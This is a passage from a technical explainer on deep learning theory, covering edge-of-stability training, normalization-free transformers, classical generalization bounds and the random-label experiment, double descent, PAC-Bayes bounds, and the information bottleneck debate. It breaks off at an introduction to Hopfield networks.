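Batch normalization may help by making the loss surface smoother. For a simple bowl, one can calculate exactly how smooth the surface must be for gradient descent to converge. Let the loss be ½Sx², where S is the curvature, and let η be the learning rate, or step size. One step of gradient descent turns x into (1 − ηS)x, so x approaches the bottom only if S is less than 2/η. With η = 0.1, that limit is 20. If S = 15, each step multiplies x by −0.5, so x jumps from side to side but approaches the bottom. If S = 21, each step multiplies x by −1.1, and after 50 steps x is 117 times as far from the bottom as it was at the start.

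Standard proofs that gradient descent works assume that the curvature of the loss surface stays below 2/η, where η is the step size. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021), Cohen, Kaur and colleagues measured the curvature in the direction where the surface curves most. To remove the randomness of mini-batches, they used the entire training set at every step, which almost nobody does in practice. In network after network, the curvature rose until it reached 2/η, then stayed at or just above that value. The loss went up and down from step to step but kept falling in the long run. When they reduced the step size from 2/200 to 2/300 partway through training, the curvature immediately began to rise again and stopped at the new limit of 300.

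Batch normalization does not prevent this. In one image network that used it, the curvature rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6 when the steps were extremely small. Training with steps small enough to remain stable would have taken at least 16,622 iterations. Training with a step size of 0.16 took 329, even though the curvature limit for that step size is only 12.5. The smoothness of the surface where training takes place therefore depends on the step size as well as the network's design. Cohen and colleagues consider this compatible with the findings of Santurkar and colleagues, but it makes smoothness harder to use as a simple explanation.

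A bowl whose curvature can change illustrates the main idea of why training does not blow up past the limit. The loss is ½yx², where y is the curvature in the x direction, and gradient descent adjusts both x and y. The slope with respect to y is ½x², which is positive whenever x is not zero, so swings in x push the curvature down. The table starts from x = 1 and y = 21, with a step size of 0.1.

| Step | x | Curvature y | Loss |
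|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 21.0 | 10.5 |
| 5 | −1.52 | 20.6 | 23.9 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 19.9 | 33.1 |
| 15 | −1.48 | 19.2 | 21.1 |
| 20 | 0.86 | 18.8 | 7.0 |

The swings grow and the loss triples, but the larger swings bring the curvature below 20, and they then die down. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024) built a theory on this effect in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*. They averaged out the swings and derived an equation for the smooth path that remains. The equation predicted the averaged loss curves of several practical types of network with high numerical accuracy.

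In a real network, something also keeps pushing the curvature back up, and nobody has explained what. The theory covers only training on the full dataset, and its derivation is informal. With small mini-batches, the curvature tends to be lower and does not always settle at a fixed value. Theorists are still working on the simpler full-dataset case, as in *A Bifurcation Theory Framework for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026). Even so, Simon and colleagues count the edge of stability among the simple empirical laws of deep learning, which they compare to Kepler's and Boyle's laws. Cohen and colleagues found it with the sort of simple experiment Rahimi had asked for, and the finding contradicted an assumption theorists had relied on for their proofs.

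### Training without normalization

Transformers mostly use layer normalization, which applies nearly the same formula to all the units of a layer for one example, instead of to one unit across a mini-batch. For years people regarded some such step as indispensable. *Transformers without Normalization* (2025) replaced it with a function called Dynamic Tanh:

DyT(x) = γ·tanh(αx) + β

The function tanh is S-shaped and levels off at −1 and 1, and training adjusts α along with γ and β. With α = 0.5, γ = 1 and β = 0, the values 2, 4, 6 and 8 become 0.76, 0.96, 0.995 and 0.999. Dynamic Tanh calculates no mean or variance, so each result depends on only one input value. Transformers with Dynamic Tanh nevertheless performed as well as or better than those with normalization.

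The idea for Dynamic Tanh came from observing layer normalization in trained transformers. *SCALAR* (2025) describes how the layer's outputs, plotted against its inputs, often formed an S-shaped curve, especially deeper in the network, which suggests that the benefit may come from squashing extreme values. *On the Mathematical Relationship Between Layer Normalization and Dynamic Activation Functions* (2025) derived a related function that handles extreme values more like layer normalization does. Dynamic Tanh shows that a deep network can train well without any step that fixes the mean and variance of its activations, which Ioffe and Szegedy had thought was why batch normalization worked. But it replaced layer normalization in transformers, so it does not settle why batch normalization helps image networks.

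*Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* (2025) studied which properties of such functions affect training, then searched a large number of candidates and found another S-shaped function that did better than both layer normalization and Dynamic Tanh on images, speech and DNA. The paper attributes most of the gain to better generalization rather than a closer fit to the training data. Internal covariate shift and a smoother loss surface were both proposed to explain faster training, so neither directly explains better generalization.

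## Random labels: why learning theory could not explain generalization

A mathematical theory of generalization had existed since the early 1970s, and researchers could use it to calculate guarantees on a model's error on new data. For deep networks, these guarantees turned out to be too weak to be useful, and a simple experiment in 2016 showed why.

### What classical theory guaranteed

If someone picks a function before looking at the data, its error on n random examples is like the result of an opinion poll. The chance that its true error exceeds the measured one by more than ε is at most e^(−2nε²). Training spoils this, because it picks the function after looking at the examples, and one of the candidates may fit them by luck. With M candidates, the chance that luck has flattered any of them is at most M times as large. Setting this chance to δ and solving for ε gives a bound that holds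 with probability at least 1 − δ:

test error ≤ training error + √((ln M + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

With 1,000 candidates, 10,000 examples and δ = 5%, the added term is 0.022, so the test error is at most 2.2 percentage points above the training error. The term grows with the richness of the class of functions and shrinks with the number of examples.

A network with continuous weights can compute infinitely many functions, so theorists needed other measures of richness. One is the VC dimension, after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. With two classes, there are 2^d ways to label d points. A class H of functions "shatters" the points if it contains a function for every one of these labellings, and

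VC(H) = the largest d for which H shatters some set of d points

A threshold unit with two inputs can produce all eight labellings of three points that do not lie on a line. It cannot produce all sixteen labellings of any four points (at the corners of a square, it fails on XOR), so its VC dimension is 3. The added term in the bound is then roughly √(VC(H)/n), ignoring a logarithmic factor.

The VC dimension of a neural network is usually at least its number of parameters. *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (Dziugaite and Roy, 2017) gives an example from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. With 55,000 training images of 784 pixels each, a first layer of only 72 units has more than 55,000 weights, which is already enough to make the VC bound useless.

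Rademacher complexity takes the actual inputs into account. Toss a coin for each input xᵢ to give it a label σᵢ of +1 or −1, find the function in H that agrees best with the tosses, and average over many rounds of tossing:

R(H) = average over σ of [ max over h in H of (1/n) Σ σᵢh(xᵢ) ]

Here h(x) is also +1 or −1, so a function that matches 90% of the tosses scores 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If H contains only one function, R(H) is 0. If H can match any sequence of tosses, R(H) is 1. The bound is

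test error ≤ training error + R(H) + a small term that shrinks as n grows

### The random-label experiment

According to an article in Communications of the ACM, theorists had long assumed that a network with too many weights could memorize its training data and then fail on anything new. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested whether real networks could do this. They used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images in ten classes, and a small version of Inception with 1,649,402 parameters, about 33 per image. They replaced every label with a random one, so a cat might be labeled a truck, and retrained the network with the same settings.

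The network still matched the random labels of all 50,000 training images, which it could do only by memorising them. On new images it was right 9.78% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing among ten classes. Other networks gave similar results.

| Network | Parameters | Training / test accuracy, true labels | Training / test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 100% / 85.75% | 100% / 9.78% |
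| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 100% / 76.07% | 99.82% / 9.86% |
| Three fully connected hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100% / 52.39% | 100% / 10.48% |

Training on random labels took longer by only a small constant factor. The networks could even fit images made of random pixels, and they began to fit these sooner than real images with random labels, perhaps because two random images are less alike than two photographs of cats. On ImageNet, a larger Inception network fitted 95.2% of more than a million random labels.

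Hornik and colleagues had already proved in 1989 that weights that fit random labels exist. Zhang and colleagues gave a simple construction that needs 2n + d weights for n images with d input values each, or about 102,000 for CIFAR-10. It projects the images onto a line, so that each has its own position, and gives each image a ReLU unit that bends just before it. A unit outputs zero for every image before its bend, so one can set the output weights from left to right, fitting one image at a time without changing the results for earlier ones. The surprise was that ordinary gradient descent found such weights too, even with settings chosen for real labels.

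The Rademacher bound fails as follows:

1. The network can fit random labels on the training images, so R(H) is close to 1. (The experiment had ten classes, but the same happens with two.)
2. With the true labels, the training error is 0.
3. The bound is therefore 0 + 1 plus a small term, so it allows a test error of 100%.
4. R(H) does not depend on the true labels, so the bound is the same for the network that is wrong on 14% of new images and for the one that is wrong on 90%.

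Counting the possible functions gives an even worse result. At 32 bits per parameter, the small Inception has 2^52,780,864 possible settings, and the bound for M candidates allows a test error of about 1,900%.

People restrain networks during training with dropout, random changes to the images, and weight decay, which keeps pulling the weights towards zero. These methods helped, but the networks did not depend on them to generalise. With random cropping and weight decay, the small Inception's test accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 89.05%, about 3 points higher than without them. On ImageNet, removing the restraints lowered accuracy from 77.84% to 59.80%, still far above the 0.1% expected from guessing. The restraints also did not prevent memorisation, since the larger Inception still fitted 91% of the random ImageNet labels with dropout and weight decay.

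The experiment rules out any explanation of generalization based only on which functions a network can represent. The same objection applies to uniform stability, a measure of how far replacing one training example can change the result, which also ignores the labels. The experiment does not refute any theorem, because a bound of 1,900% is true but useless, and it does not show that networks memorise their training data when the labels are real. An explanation could still depend on the labels, or on the particular weights that training reaches. Zhang and colleagues concluded that nobody had yet found "a precise formal measure under which these enormous models are simple".

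### Double descent

Zhang and colleagues also randomised only some of the labels. The networks fitted all of them, including the wrong ones, but test error rose steadily with the share of wrong labels instead of jumping to the level of guessing. Textbooks had warned against fitting noise like this. They usually explained that test error falls as a model gets more parameters and captures more of the real pattern, then rises as it begins to fit the noise.

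Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, extended the curve of test error against model size past the point where the model fits every training example. They trained networks with one hidden layer on 4,000 MNIST images. Test error peaked at around 40,000 parameters (the number of images times the ten outputs), or about 50 hidden units, and fell again in larger networks. This pattern, called double descent, was clearest in a simpler model whose hidden units had fixed random weights. Trained on 10,000 images, this model had no predictive ability with 10,000 hidden units, but with many more it did better than the best small model.

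At the peak, the model has barely enough parameters to fit the examples, so it has to fit them erratically. With more parameters, there are many ways to fit them, and the test error depends on which one training reaches. Training can lead to certain solutions over others even though nobody programmed it to. For example, suppose a single unit adds up its two weighted inputs, and its only training example has both inputs equal to 1 and a right output of 2. The weights (1, 1), (2, 0) and (5, −3) all fit. Each step of gradient descent changes the weights by a multiple of the inputs, so if both weights start at 0, they stay equal and training ends at (1, 1). This is also the solution with the smallest norm, or length, which is √2, compared with 2 and 5.8 for the other two.

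Belkin and colleagues proposed that larger models can fit the data with smoother functions, which have smaller norms, and that training tends to find these functions. When they fitted a curve to ten points using random ReLU units, the norm (scaled for the number of units) fell from 695 with 40 units to 159 with 4,000, and the curve looked smoother.

A small norm cannot be the whole explanation. Zhang and colleagues had calculated the smallest-norm solution for one method on MNIST, and it had a test error of 1.2%. Preprocessing the images halved the error but raised the norm from about 220 to 390. The formula for the peak has limits too. It implies that a network needs about a billion parameters to fit ImageNet exactly, although a far smaller Inception fitted 95% of the random labels. (The formula concerns matching every output value, whereas to get a label right, the correct output only has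 to be the largest.)

Double descent had been seen before, and it also occurs outside neural networks. *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020) cites physics papers from 1989 and 1990 on simple learning systems, and Belkin and colleagues found the same curve in random forests.

### Benign overfitting

Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out exactly when fitting noise does little harm, for a model that predicts with a weighted sum of its inputs. They considered the smallest-norm weights that fit n noisy examples perfectly. Suppose that the inputs vary a lot in k directions, and only slightly, by equal amounts, in p others. Apart from constant factors, the extra test error due to noise in the labels is the variance of the noise times

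k/n + n/p

With 1,000 examples, 5 important directions and 100,000 unimportant ones, this is 5/1,000 + 1,000/100,000 = 0.015. With only 10,000 unimportant directions, it is 0.105. The model fits the labels exactly, including their noise, but the smallest-norm solution spreads that noise over 100,000 tiny adjustments that nearly cancel out on a new input. If the variances λ in the unimportant directions differ, the effective number of directions, (Σλ)²/Σλ², replaces the actual number, p.

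To fit noise and still predict well, this model needs many more unimportant directions than examples, so the extra parameters are necessary. The total variance of those directions must also be small compared with the number of examples, or they will distort the model's estimate of the real pattern. The theorem fully explains how a model can fit noise and still predict well, but only when its features are fixed in advance. Deep networks learn their features, which is much of what makes them useful.

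### A bound for the weights that training found

Dziugaite and Roy looked for a guarantee for actual networks. They used a PAC-Bayes bound, a type that David McAllester developed in the 1990s, which depends on how much the data changed one's beliefs about the weights. Before training, choose a probability distribution P over possible weights, here a cloud around the random starting values. After training, choose another cloud, Q, around the trained weights. If the network draws its weights afresh from Q for every prediction, then with probability at least 1 − δ

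KL(training error ‖ test error) ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/δ)) / (n − 1)

KL(Q‖P) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much Q differs from P. It is large if the trained weights are far from their starting values or have to be very precise. If random changes to the weights don't harm the predictions, Q can be broad and the divergence is smaller.

Dziugaite and Roy trained a network with 600 hidden units and 471,000 parameters to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. They then used gradient descent again to adjust Q and make the bound as low as possible. KL(Q‖P) came to 5,144, which makes the right-hand side about 0.094. With weights drawn at random from Q, the network misclassified 2.8% of the training images, so the bound limits its test error to 16.1%. Its measured test error was 3.4%.

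For networks with up to five times as many parameters, the bounds stayed between 16% and 23%. For a network trained on random labels, KL(Q‖P) was 201,131 and the bound was 135%, which is useless because an error rate cannot exceed 100%. The method therefore distinguishes real labels from random ones, which Rademacher complexity could not do. The KL(Q‖P) of 201,131 for random labels is about 290,000 bits, and the 5,144 for real labels is about 7,400 bits. Listing the labels takes 55,000 bits, so the network trained on real labels had learned something much more compact than a list of answers.

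This bound isn't useful in practice, because testing on held-out images gives a tighter bound of about 3%. It also applies to the shaken network, not the original, and the task was easy. But it was apparently the first bound below 100% for a trained network with more parameters than examples, and it attributes generalization to a property of the trained weights, namely that a large region of weights around them works almost as well.

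### When uniform convergence fails

Many other bounds from these years used some measure of the weights' size instead of their number. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, calculated two of them for five-layer networks trained on increasing numbers n of MNIST examples. The test error fell as 1/n^0.43, but the bounds grew as n^0.68, since the weights moved further from their starting values with more data to fit. With 16 times as many examples, the test error would fall to less than a third, while the bounds would become more than six times as large. These networks learned from one example at a time, and the bounds behaved better with larger batches.

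Nagarajan and Kolter blamed uniform convergence, the technique behind almost all generalization bounds. It requires training error and test error to be close for every function in a class at once, on nearly every possible training set. Limiting the class to functions that training actually produces makes this easier to satisfy, but they showed that uniform convergence can fail even then.

In one of their examples, a network has to tell which of two spheres a point is on. The spheres are in 1,000 dimensions and have radii of 1 and 1.1. A network with 100,000 hidden units learned to do this well. The researchers then moved every training point to the nearest place on the other sphere and changed its label to match. The network got all of these points wrong, because its boundary was bent slightly around each training point. Yet the moved points were just as likely to be drawn as a training set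 as the original ones. A uniform bound therefore has to cover this network on the moved points, where its measured error is 100% and its true error is tiny, so the bound cannot be much below 100%.

They conjectured that deep networks in general learn boundaries that are simple on a large scale but have microscopic irregularities, which almost never affect a new example. Shaking or compressing a network may remove these irregularities, which would explain why the bounds that worked were for modified networks. Their result does not cover training with explicit restraints such as weight decay. It also concerns bounds that limit the gap in both directions, though existing techniques produce bounds of this kind. They showed that PAC-Bayes bounds on the original network fail in their examples too.

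### Testing forty measures

One can also give up on guarantees and look for a property of a trained network that predicts the size of its generalization gap. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) compared more than 40 candidates. They chose three values for each of seven settings, such as depth, width and learning rate, and trained a network on CIFAR-10 for each of the 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations. They aimed for about the same low training loss in every network, so that differences in loss would not predict the gap, and all but a few networks reached it.

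Given two networks, a good measure should be higher for the one with the larger generalization gap. The score, Kendall's τ, is the share of pairs a measure ranks correctly minus the share it ranks wrongly.

| Measure | All pairs | Only depth differs | Only dropout differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| VC dimension | −0.251 | −0.909 | 0 |
| Spectral bound (how far each layer can stretch its input) | −0.537 | −0.908 | −0.762 |
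| Path norm (combined strength of all routes from input to output) | 0.373 | 0.934 | 0.270 |
| PAC-Bayes bound | 0.293 | 0.546 | −0.076 |
| Sharpness (how small a change in the weights can do harm), adjusted for the size of each weight | 0.484 | 0.824 | 0.148 |

VC dimension and the spectral bound did worse than guessing. Deeper networks had smaller generalization gaps in this experiment, even though they have more parameters. The best sharpness measure ranked about 74% of pairs correctly, which supports the idea that networks generalize better when small changes to their weights do little harm to their performance.

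These scores can mislead. Jiang and colleagues calculated that a measure that tracked only depth, and otherwise guessed, would score 0.362. They therefore also averaged the scores over groups of networks that differed in a single setting. The depth-only measure then fell to 0.11, while the best sharpness measure reached 0.516. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) argued that an average can still hide failures, and found that no measure robustly predicted the effects of width and depth. Two of the original measures, which combine sharpness with the size of the weights, had averaged 0.360 and 0.398. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) describes their explanatory power as limited.

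### The case that nothing needed rethinking

In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) argues that understanding deep learning "does not require rethinking generalization, and it never did". He thinks theorists were wrong to try to restrict which functions a model can represent, because a model can be as flexible as one likes if it is also biased toward simple functions among those that fit the data. *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* (2020) made a similar argument in terms of probabilities.

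Wilson's main example is a polynomial with terms up to x¹⁵⁰ and a penalty on each coefficient that increases with the power of x. If the data lie on a straight line, the fit with the smallest penalty is that line. If the data are pure noise, the polynomial uses its higher powers and fits the noise perfectly. A well-understood model therefore behaves just as networks did in the random-label experiment. A Gaussian process, an older statistical method, also reproduces the results for partly random labels on CIFAR-10.

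The bound he relies on is a small change to the one for M candidates, which treats them all alike. Suppose that before seeing the data, one gives each function h a share P(h) of the total probability. Then the same reasoning leads to

test error ≤ training error + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

If all M functions get equal shares, this is the old bound. If simple functions get larger shares, the bound for a simple function is low, no matter how many complicated functions the model can also represent. A function that takes C bits to store can have a share of roughly 2^−C, so the bound depends on the size of the compressed network instead of the number of parameters. For a network that fits 50,000 training images perfectly, the bound is below 20% if the compressed file is smaller than about 700 bytes. That is very small, but the file can leave out the architecture and anything else that does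 not depend on the data. Wilson cites a bound of 16.6% on CIFAR-10 for a network with millions of parameters.

This is a strong case against treating double descent and benign overfitting as unique to deep learning, since both occur in linear models. It also provides the formal measure of simplicity that Zhang and colleagues had found missing. But it does not cover every network that generalizes. Nagarajan and Kolter's argument implies that a bound of this kind would stay close to 100% for the network that learned the two spheres.

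A larger gap is that the network, unlike the polynomial, was not designed to prefer simple functions. Researchers calculate the bound after training, when they can measure how far the network compresses. If it compresses to a small file, they have good reason to expect low test error, but this does not explain why training produced a compressible network when the same architecture could have memorised every label.

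Wilson concedes much of this. He calls it a "fascinating open question" why larger networks seem to be more biased toward simple solutions, and he suggests that the weights that produce simple functions fill a larger share of the space of possible weights as networks grow. Almost any search for weights that fit the data would then find simple functions. He cites experiments in which researchers drew weights at random until a network happened to fit its training data, and these networks generalized about as well as those trained by gradient descent. If he is right, the bias comes mostly from the architecture, and one would have to explain why simple functions take up so much of its weight space. Simon and colleagues look to the training process instead, and they would rather predict typical behavior accurately than prove guarantees for the worst case.

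## The information bottleneck: a proposed general theory and its tests

While other theorists worked on better bounds, Naftali Tishby of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem offered a theory that was supposed to explain why networks generalize, what their hidden layers do and why depth helps. It concerns how much information each layer keeps about the input. (This is a different kind of compression from Wilson's, which concerns the size of the file that stores the network.)

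### Information in bits

Suppose that an input X is one of 4,096 equally likely patterns. Since 4,096 is 2¹², it takes 12 yes-or-no questions to identify the pattern, so X carries 12 bits. This quantity is its entropy, H(X). The mutual information between X and a layer's activity T is the number of bits one learns about X by seeing T:

I(X;T) = H(X) − H(X|T)

H(X|T) is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, once T is known. If T reveals only which of 64 equal groups the pattern belongs to, 64 patterns are still possible. That leaves 6 bits of uncertainty, so the mutual information is 12 − 6 = 6 bits. If every pattern produces a different T, the mutual information is 12 bits. Stretching or relabelling the values of T doesn't change the mutual information as long as different values stay different, so in principle one can use it to compare layers of very different networks.

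Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, defined the best representation of X for predicting a label Y as the one that minimises

I(X;T) − β·I(T;Y)

The score adds one point for each bit that T keeps about the input and subtracts β points for each bit it keeps about the label, so lower is better. If half of the 4,096 patterns have each label, the label carries 1 bit, and three possible representations score as follows.

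| What T reveals | I(X;T) | I(T;Y) | Score with β = 0.5 | Score with β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The exact pattern | 12 | 1 | 11.5 | 7 |
| Only the label | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | −4 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a large enough β, the best representation keeps the information about the label and discards the other 11 bits. In 2015 Tishby and Noga Zaslavsky suggested that the layers of a trained deep network come close to this ideal.

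### Fitting, then compression

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, tested the idea on a network small enough to measure. It had 12 binary inputs, which gave 4,096 possible patterns, and its layers narrowed from 12 units to 2. The units used tanh, so their values lay between −1 and 1. To calculate the information, they divided this range into 30 equal bins and recorded only which bin each unit's value fell into. They trained 50 such networks from different starting weights and plotted each layer's I(X;T) against its I(T;Y) during training.

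The plots showed two phases. The layers gained information about the label during the first few hundred passes through the data, then slowly lost information about the input over thousands more. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby believed this compression was "largely responsible for the absence of overfitting" in deep learning. The idea is appealing because a network that has merged 4,096 patterns into a few groups needs examples of each group rather than every pattern.

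Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed the compression to the randomness of mini-batches. Early in training, most mini-batches push the weights in similar directions. Once the error is small, the directions mostly differ, and the weights move randomly among settings that fit the data. They argued that this random movement removes information about the input that isn't needed to predict the labels.

The argument also offered a reason for using many layers. If random wandering takes about e^k steps to remove k units of information, removing 6 units in one layer takes about 403 steps, while removing 2 units in each of three layers takes about 22 in total. In the experiments, a network with six hidden layers captured all the information about the label within 400 passes, while one with a single hidden layer had not done so after 10,000.

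One of their results fitted the theory less well. When they trained on only 5% of the patterns, the compression phase also removed much of the information about the label, and they attributed most of the overfitting to this phase.

The theory describes the inside of a network, but it reduces each layer to two numbers. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby thought little else was worth knowing. Because networks with quite different weights ended up at nearly the same points on the plot of these numbers, they concluded that attempts to interpret single neurons "can be meaningless".

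### Reception

Quanta Magazine's *New Theory Cracks Open the Black Box of Deep Learning* (2017) brought the work to a wide audience. Alex Alemi of Google Research told the magazine the bottleneck could become very important to deep network research, and the physicist Kyle Cranmer said it felt right as a general principle of learning. Geoffrey Hinton emailed Tishby after watching a recording of one of his talks. Other researchers doubted that the theory fully explained deep learning's success.

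The blogger Adrian Colyer wrote in *Opening the black box of deep neural networks via information* (2017) that the paper "fully justifies all of the excitement surrounding it". Nine days later, in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (2017), he gave readers what he called an important update, an anonymous conference submission that criticised the paper.

### Three claims that did not hold in general

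Saxe, Bansal and colleagues tested the theory in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (2018). They ran Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's code and saw the same two phases. When they replaced tanh with ReLU, which most modern networks used, the network's information about the input rose throughout training, with no compression, and the network still generalized well. Two other ways of estimating the information showed the same contrast between tanh and ReLU.

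They also found every combination of compression and generalization:

| | Generalized well | Overfitted |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed | tanh network | tanh network trained on 30% of the patterns |
| Did not compress | ReLU network | network whose units only add |

To test whether randomness causes compression, they removed it by training on the whole dataset at every step. The tanh network compressed just as much. They also pointed out a gap in the argument. Random wandering makes it uncertain which weights a training run will end with, but I(X;T) concerns uncertainty about the input in one network whose weights are known. Maximising uncertainty about the weights need not increase uncertainty about the input.

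Saxe and colleagues found something like the proposed compression when they gave a network 30 useful inputs and 70 useless ones. Information about the useless inputs fell, as it should, but this happened while the network was fitting the data rather than in a later phase. The total information about the input still rose.

An even simpler counterexample is a network whose layers are all invertible, so that one can reconstruct the input exactly from any of them. *How not to train your neural network using the information bottleneck*, the abstract of a talk, points out that some such networks generalize as well as the best other networks, even though they cannot have discarded any information about the input.

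### What the bins measured

The compression in the tanh network was itself doubtful. For example, suppose a tanh unit with a single weight receives eight equally likely inputs (−4, −3, −2, −1, 1, 2, 3 and 4), which carry 3 bits. If the unit's output range, from −1 to 1, is divided into 30 equal bins, each bin is about 0.067 wide and the last one starts at 0.933.

| Weight | Unit's values for inputs 1, 2, 3 and 4 | Bins in use (negative inputs included) | Measured information | True information |
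|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.010, 0.020, 0.030, 0.040 | 2 | 1 bit | 3 bits |
| 0.1 | 0.100, 0.197, 0.291, 0.380 | 8 | 3 bits | 3 bits |
| 2 | 0.964, 0.9993, 0.99999, 0.9999998 | 2 | 1 bit | 3 bits |

As the weight grows, the measured information rises and then falls, even though the unit has learned nothing and its eight outputs always differ from one another. At a weight of 2, the tanh unit is saturated, so its outputs for all the positive inputs fall in the last bin. ReLU outputs move further apart as the weight grows, so equal-sized bins separate them better. Weights usually grow during training, and this growth is enough to produce a compression phase with tanh but not with ReLU.

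The true mutual information between the inputs and a layer could not have shown any phases. For continuous inputs, Amjad and Geiger (2018) proved in *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle* that it is infinite, because a unit's exact value can encode the inputs to unlimited precision. With 4,096 separate inputs and tanh units, it is 12 bits for almost any weights. When Saxe and colleagues used bins as fine as the computer's own number format, most layers stayed at 12 bits throughout training. Nothing in the network determines which bins are right, and most of the compression disappeared when they spaced the bins evenly along the unit's weighted sum instead of its output.

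Binning also removes a property that made mutual information attractive, its invariance to rescaling. If a hidden layer's units only sum their inputs, halving all the weights into the layer and doubling the weights out of it leaves the network's function and generalization unchanged, but changes its measured information. Saxe and colleagues originally stressed the choice of tanh. The abstract of a later version of their paper emphasizes measurement more, and attributes the theory's claims to "assumptions made to compute a finite mutual information".

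Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had foreseen part of this problem. They wrote in 2017 that mutual information cannot distinguish a simple deterministic rule from a random one, and that adding a little noise would fix this. But the noise in their experiment was in the labels, not the hidden units, so the true I(X;T) was still 12 bits. They had also defended the generality of their findings by repeating the experiment with a different rule and network, where the same phases appeared. This does not answer the objection, because they measured information in a similar way. Shwartz-Ziv's thesis under Tishby, *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022), still included the 2017 paper, which no peer-reviewed venue had published, along with a 2019 manuscript on compression and generalization.

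### Compression as clustering

Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, made noise part of the network by adding a small random number to every hidden unit's output, both during and after training. The information is then finite, and it falls when two values come so close together that the noise makes them hard to tell apart. A moderate amount of noise hardly affected performance. A network trained on handwritten digits made about 51 errors with it and 50 without.

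Measuring the information was still hard. For one small network, a guaranteed level of accuracy would have required 4 billion samples, so the researchers used 4 million after checking that the estimate was stable. The tanh network did compress information when its responses to inputs of the same class gathered into tight clusters. Binned measurements of ordinary networks tracked the same clustering. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had therefore observed a real change in how a layer's responses are arranged during training, though it was not a loss of information.

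But the clustering did not explain generalization. Goldfeld and colleagues trained the same network with a constraint that kept its units from saturating. Compression almost vanished, and test accuracy rose from 97% to 98%. In the unconstrained network, the test loss began to rise after about 3,200 passes while two layers were still compressing. They also built a small example that compressed despite using a leaky ReLU, which never levels off, so saturation is not the only cause of compression. University courses now teach this interpretation. *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026), for example, presents the theory with a warning that binned estimates may track clustering.

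### Recent versions and tests

Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, tried to fix the theory using synergy, the information that inputs provide only in combination. In XOR, either input alone gives 0 bits about the output and both together give 1, so the synergy is 1 bit. They replaced I(X;T) with a quantity based on synergy and found a compression phase with all five activation functions they tried, including ReLU. In image networks of different depths, more synergy went with a smaller generalization gap (a correlation of −0.79). These results may be useful, but they do not support the original claim, because a fall in the new quantity is not a loss of information about the input. They also still used bins, because better estimators were too slow to run throughout training.

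A cleaner test uses units that can only output 0 or 1, which makes the information finite without bins or added noise. The information is still hard to measure in wide layers, because 20 such units have about a million possible patterns. Nearly every test image may produce its own pattern, and the estimate then reflects only the number of images. Nothnagel and Geiger (2026), in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, therefore concentrated on layers of about ten units, training 375 networks on four datasets.

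Compression was common. In most experiments the information about the input ended at least 25% below its peak, and in one network for recognising digits it fell to little more than the 3.3 bits needed to tell ten classes apart. But compression had no consistent relation to accuracy. With one design, the networks that kept less information were more accurate (a correlation of −0.76), while with another they were less accurate (0.86). Nothnagel and Geiger suggest that a layer can lose information by dropping irrelevant details or by becoming useless for the task, and I(X;T) alone does not distinguish the two. The networks were small, like those the theory was based on, and here the measurement was sound.

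For large networks, Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi replaced mutual information with a measure of how well a layer's input can be reconstructed from its output (*Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, 2026). In seven of nine ImageNet networks, the recoverable share of the input's variation fell from nearly all in the first layer to between 10% and 40% in the last. The most consistent predictor was the number of dimensions in which the layer's input actually varied, divided by the number of output channels. Four layers of one network had the same shape, but their recoverable shares ranged from 38% to 85%. Compared with random weights, trained weights did not change recoverability consistently across networks. This suggests that much of the loss occurs because a layer has too few outputs for the variety in its input, which can also happen with random weights.

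The bottleneck is better established as a training objective, where engineers deliberately add noise and penalise the information a layer keeps. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses it this way, but also describes the rise and later fall of I(X;T) as if it were an established fact about training, much as people kept citing internal covariate shift. Simon and colleagues think some account of learning as compression will probably prove right, but say it still has to explain how architecture and training cause the compression. Tishby's explanation was the random wandering of the weights, but his network compressed just as much without it.

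## Very wide networks: the case that mathematics could solve

Tishby wanted one principle that would cover every network. Physicists often look instead for a system they can solve exactly, and one way to get one is to make the system very large. Nobody can follow every molecule in a bottle of gas, but the pressure is easy to calculate because the differences between molecules average out. The same approach works for some neural networks.

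### Hopfield's memory

In 1982 the physicist John Hopfield described a network that stores patterns and recovers them from damaged copies. It has N units, each with a value of +1 or −1, and every unit connects to every other. The weight between units i and j comes from a formula:

w_ij = (1/N) × the sum, over all stored patterns, of (value of i × value of j)

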